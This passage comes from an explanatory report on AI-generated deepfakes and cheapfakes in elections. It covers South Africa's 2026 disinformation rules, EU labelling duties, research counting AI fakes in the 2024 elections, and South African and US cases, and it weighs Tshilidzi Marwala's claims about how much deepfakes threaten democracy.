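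Timing is a harder problem because Marwala's rule that humans must check AI's output applies where speed is not critical. Speed is critical on the last day of a campaign, and a forger would have good reason to wait until then.

### What the law required in late 2026

South Africa's electoral commission issued a Disinformation Code on 4 September for the local elections of 4 November 2026. The commission's *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026) sets out the main duties. Parties and candidates had to label AI-generated content clearly before distributing it. They also had to retract and correct false or misleading information within 36 hours of learning about it, and report online disinformation within the same time to Real411, a public complaints platform. Polity's *The Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation*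 (2026) explains that Real411's administrator could investigate complaints and recommend remedies to the commission and to digital platforms.

The Code answered two questions that Marwala had left open in 2020. It made parties, candidates and people acting for them responsible, and it allowed satire and parody. But it did not apply to anonymous people with no link to a party, and a party that learned of a fake on the eve of the vote could wait until after the polls closed to correct it. The Code also applied only until the results were declared.

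The Municipal Electoral Act contains an older, broader ban that does not depend on the Code. The Herald's *How SA is trying to deepfake-proof November election* (2026) reports that the Act prohibits intentionally publishing false information to disrupt an election or influence its outcome. The ban is in section 69(2), according to the Government Gazette's *Electoral Code of Conduct on Countering Disinformation in the Local Government Elections* (2026), the June draft of the new rules. Because the ban depends on falsehood and intent, it could cover a slowed-down clip as well as a deepfake. SAnews' *IEC flags generative AI and hyper-local disinformation as risk* reports that the commission also said it would use the Cybercrimes Act against people who intentionally spread harmful digital disinformation. These measures are narrower than the general deepfake law Marwala had asked for.

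The EU requires labels all year round. Since 2 August 2026, under its AI Act, organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose this to the people who see them, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Companies that provide the AI systems must also mark their output so that software can recognise it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Deepfakes made before August need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

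Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI tools for making fake nude images of people. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The ban covers the kind of abuse that made up nearly all the deepfakes counted in 2019. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to limit the spread of illegal AI-made content.

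The EU's labelling duty has some large gaps for elections. It covers only AI-made content, so a clip slowed down with ordinary software needs no label. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private citizen who forges a candidate's voice at home doesn't have to disclose the deepfake. A forger who means to deceive voters is also unlikely to label the result.

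## What AI fakes did in the 2024 elections

AI-made content appeared in most countries that held national elections in 2024, but in small amounts. Researchers found no good evidence that it decided any major election. Many of the people who made it were not trying to deceive anyone. Falsehoods spread without AI were far more common, including in South Africa.

### Three attempts to count

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, made the widest count. Its researchers searched media reports on the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and recorded every political use of generative AI they found. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) reports 215 incidents across 80% of these countries. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents and foreign actors 20%, while 46%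 had no known source. According to CIVICUS, India and the United States had 30 each, so the other 48 countries averaged about three.

CIVICUS wrongly describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation. IPIE also counted honest uses, and by CIVICUS's own account 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial. IPIE classed 69% of all incidents as harmful, but it based this on how reports portrayed them, and it says the effect of AI on any particular election remains difficult to measure (IPIE, 2025).

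Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, checked for intent to deceive in all 78 cases that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world. They found none in 39 of the cases, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. These included parodies, translated speeches and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice. Kapoor and Narayanan also put chatbots' wrong answers in this group, although these can mislead voters even when nobody intends it. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

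Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. That is convincing for a single clip, but less convincing for a forger who wants a different clip for each of 200 wards and would have to pay that amount 200 times. The list may also have many gaps, as they acknowledge. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023.

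Meta reported the lowest figure. Its president of global affairs, Clegg (2024), wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated in 11 major elections, including South Africa's. He gives no total, so readers can't work out the number of fakes. The percentage is also a share of items rather than views, so a fake watched by a million people counts the same as one watched by ten. Meta was assessing its own safeguards, and CIVICUS found that no other large platform had published comparable results.

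Clegg also reports that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the US election. Plenty of people evidently wanted such pictures, though many may have been joking. Anyone Meta refused could try another company's tool.

Cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes wherever somebody compared the two. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project ratio of seven to one for the US election, and a ratio of more than 20 to one for Bangladesh. At seven to one, AI fakes would still be one in eight of these items, far more than Meta's 1%. The gap probably reflects what each group counted, since Meta's total presumably includes written falsehoods without doctored media.

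### South Africa's vote of 29 May 2024

In South Africa's 2024 election, the African National Congress (ANC) lost its parliamentary majority for the first time since 1994. The best-known fake of the campaign was a video in which Donald Trump seemed to urge South Africans to vote for uMkhonto weSizwe (the MK Party), a new party led by the former president Jacob Zuma. Zuma's daughter, Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, shared it on X, where it got more than 150,000 views. She later won a seat in parliament, according to *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*, a review by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online disinformation.

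She may not have expected anyone to believe the video. DFRLab infers from the several laughing emojis in her post that she knew it was fake. X labelled the video as manipulated media. At least two other users replied with fake Trump endorsements of their own, one for the Inkatha Freedom Party and the other for the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF).

Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024) argues that many people could have spotted fakes like this one. The figures were static and glitchy, the speech was robotic, and some clips still carried the watermark of the tool that made them. The Institute for Security Studies' *Disinformation, governance and the South African election* describes the Trump clip as more convincing, especially its sound, and suggests that viewers rejected it mainly because Trump was so unlikely to endorse a South African party. If so, a clip of a local politician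 saying something believable would be harder to spot.

Other fakes showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ANC won, and the rapper Eminem insulting the party. Although the impersonations were poor, people viewed them hundreds of thousands of times.

Most of the false information that Africa Check's staff saw had nothing to do with AI, though they had expected a flood of AI fakes of Ramaphosa and ballot boxes. People passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally, invented "leaked" memos, and posted harmless footage of ballots as proof of fraud. DFRLab gives another example, a claim that the pens at polling stations contained evaporating ink.

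One of the most persistent rumours was that if you didn't vote, officials would count your vote for the ANC. DFRLab traced it to at least 2011, and the electoral commission had already denied it in 2019. When Africa Check corrected it in a TikTok video with an AI presenter called Zanele, one user asked how anybody could know that Africa Check was genuine.

A labelled AI image could also become misinformation once somebody removed the label. In April 2024 an artist posted a picture of a road full of potholes below Table Mountain and marked it as AI art. Two weeks later a Facebook user posted it as a real photograph of Cape Town.

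DFRLab found no evidence that AI footage affected the result. But neither group counted all the false claims in circulation, so their conclusion that AI played a limited part is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate. DFRLab also points out that Meta and X had cut researchers' access to their data.

### The cloned Biden voice

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask them not to vote in the state's primary. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. The Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired him.

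Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, that rules against such calls already existed, and that nobody knows whether it stopped anyone from voting. They are right on all three points, but the call shows how a fake could lose a candidate votes without changing anyone's opinion.

### Were the fears overblown?

*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper that reviews research on persuasion, argues in detail that fears about deepfakes were overstated. Those fears rest on the assumption that a good enough fake will move a lot of votes, but campaigns already spend fortunes trying to do that and mostly fail. An analysis of 40 field experiments in American general elections estimated that advertising and campaign contact had, on average, zero effect on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754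 political adverts each over eight months, and the effect on turnout was tiny.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that people mostly seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe. A simple edit is good enough for them, and even an excellent deepfake won't persuade people who believe otherwise.

This is strong evidence against the idea that AI fakes can easily change how a whole country votes, but weaker evidence about what a single fake can do. Voters know that an advert is an advert, whereas a forged recording of a candidate taking a bribe looks like proof. A small effect can also decide a close race. If 3,000 people vote in a ward and the winner leads by 20 votes, the result changes if 11 of the winner's voters switch to the runner-up. Those 11 people are less than 0.4% of the voters, a shift that no national study would detect.

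Newer studies in *Science* and *Nature* found that conversations with chatbots could sway some undecided voters, according to Digital Watch's *Campaigning in the age of generative AI*. A chatbot making an argument isn't a deepfake, but the finding counts against the view that digital persuasion hardly ever works.

*Brave New Ballot*, by the international election-support organisation IFES, warns governments not to relax because of the early evidence. The Munich Security Conference gives the same warning and expects the risks to grow as AI content spreads and persuasive tools improve. One reason for caution is that the counts are too low. IPIE relied on media reports, so it would have missed fakes in countries with few journalists and in languages that nobody monitors. Private messages are also largely invisible to outsiders. Africa Check received the fake Biden video through a WhatsApp tip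 line only because somebody chose to forward it.

The undercounting affects cheapfakes and written rumours as well as deepfakes. It would change the ratio of deepfakes to the other two only if deepfakes were especially common in private chats. That is possible for cloned voices, since a fake voice note fits naturally into a WhatsApp group.

A small number of fakes could also badly damage trust. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* describes research that found no conclusive evidence that AI content had altered a major result, though the researchers warned that it could erode trust in information generally. South African surveys are consistent with this. An analysis by the Institute for Security Studies reported that the share of people confident that they could recognise fake news fell from 62% in 2023 to 52% in 2025/26, and that only 18%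 said they regularly checked election information before liking or sharing it. These figures don't show that AI caused the fall, and confidence in recognising fake news is different from trust in elections.

*Don't Panic Yet* reports that people across 40 countries were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This makes voters harder to fool, but it also makes it easier for a politician to dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

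The point about better tools is the weakest part of the reply, at least for 2024. Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024) noted that AI images were still imprecise, which helped experts debunk them, and that advantage has been shrinking. But the South African fakes spread widely despite looking terrible, so their lack of realism doesn't seem to be what limited their effect.

The warnings may also have helped. CIVICUS suggests that public awareness and preparation by platforms and civil society limited the damage in 2024. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed because we don't know what would have happened without the warnings.

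### The elections of 2025 and 2026

CIVICUS found no comprehensive figures for 2025, partly because news coverage of the subject had declined. A count based on news reports, like IPIE's, could therefore fall even if the number of fakes rose. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported in April that most US state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI.

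South Africa held local elections on 4 November 2026. In February, its electoral commission had repeated a forecast by the country's editors' forum of a "flurry of deepfakes", according to SAnews. The public complaints platform Real411 received 184 complaints between 31 July and 31 August, 60% of them about elections, according to Moxii Africa's *Electoral stakeholders target online disinformation ahead of local government elections*. By 6 November, a researcher at Stellenbosch University put the number of reported items of election-related content at about 700, according to Moxii Africa's *IEC emerges as major disinformation target as vote counting continues*.

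These totals combine AI fakes with everything else, so they can't show whether the expected flurry arrived. They also depend on where people can see content and report it. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) breaks down a batch of 34 complaints, of which 20 were about X and only three about WhatsApp. The WhatsApp count may understate how many falsehoods spread there.

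The individual cases look much like those of 2024. Africa Check investigated an image of President Cyril Ramaphosa leaning out of a car and throwing cash to people by the roadside. Renaldo Gouws, a former member of parliament, had first posted it on 26 October. allAfrica's *Ignore AI-Generated Image of ANC Leader Ramaphosa 'Buying Votes'* (2026) reports that the banknotes were the wrong shape, some of the hands were odd, and a detector found a high chance that AI was used. Gouws had used the image to advertise a video that included a real news clip, in which Ramaphosa appears to pay an elderly woman R2,000 for jerseys. Other people then shared the image without warning that it was fake.

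Genuine footage also led to false claims. On 2 November a TikTok user posted a video of election officials in a car with a ballot box, and others shared it as proof of vote rigging. allAfrica's *Video of South African Electoral Commission Officials Transporting Ballots Is Not Evidence* (2026) explains that the officials were carrying a sealed box used for home visits. The false claim concerned the transport of ballot boxes, which the commission had named in February as one of the procedures most vulnerable to manipulation.

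Tom Gshlain of the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change, which monitored social media before the vote, said that making anyone appear to say anything could cost less than a mobile data bundle (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*). He also warned that anyone caught on a real clip could now claim it was made with AI.

### Marwala's claims against this record

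Marwala wrote in 2020 that deepfakes offered an opportunity to swing elections, and people did try. Fakes of politicians appeared in many countries and cost almost nothing to make, and in New Hampshire somebody used one to try to keep voters at home. He also quoted a prediction that deepfakes, then a weapon against women, would become a political tool, and they did. Women are still the main targets of fake nudes, and Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, researchers quoted by CIVICUS, fear that the focus on elections draws attention away from them.

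The evidence weakens his case for the importance of AI. In his October 2024 keynote he called deepfakes and similar technologies serious threats to global democracy but didn't mention cheapfakes, which were much more common. His 2020 article fits the evidence better, though only by accident, because its leading example was a cheapfake, a slowed-down clip of Nancy Pelosi. In 2024 somebody used the same technique to make Kamala Harris seem to slur her words in a speech.

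Marwala's statement that "we have seen" deepfakes undermine elections fits the New Hampshire call, if an attempt to undermine an election counts. If he meant that deepfakes had changed results, DFRLab had found no evidence of this in South Africa two months before he spoke there. If he meant that they had damaged trust, nobody has measured how much of the damage came from AI.

The 2024 record can't establish whether a deepfake can swing an election, which is a separate question from whether one did. To show that the fake Trump clip changed the result, a researcher would need to know how many of its 150,000 views came from South African voters, how many of those voters switched, and whether the switches exceeded the margin. Even on the very generous assumption that every view was a different voter and 1% of them switched to the MK Party, the clip would have moved 1,500 votes, in an election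 where the ANC finished about ten percentage points short of a majority. It almost certainly didn't decide who governed the country, but 1,500 votes in the right place would be enough to decide a close local election.
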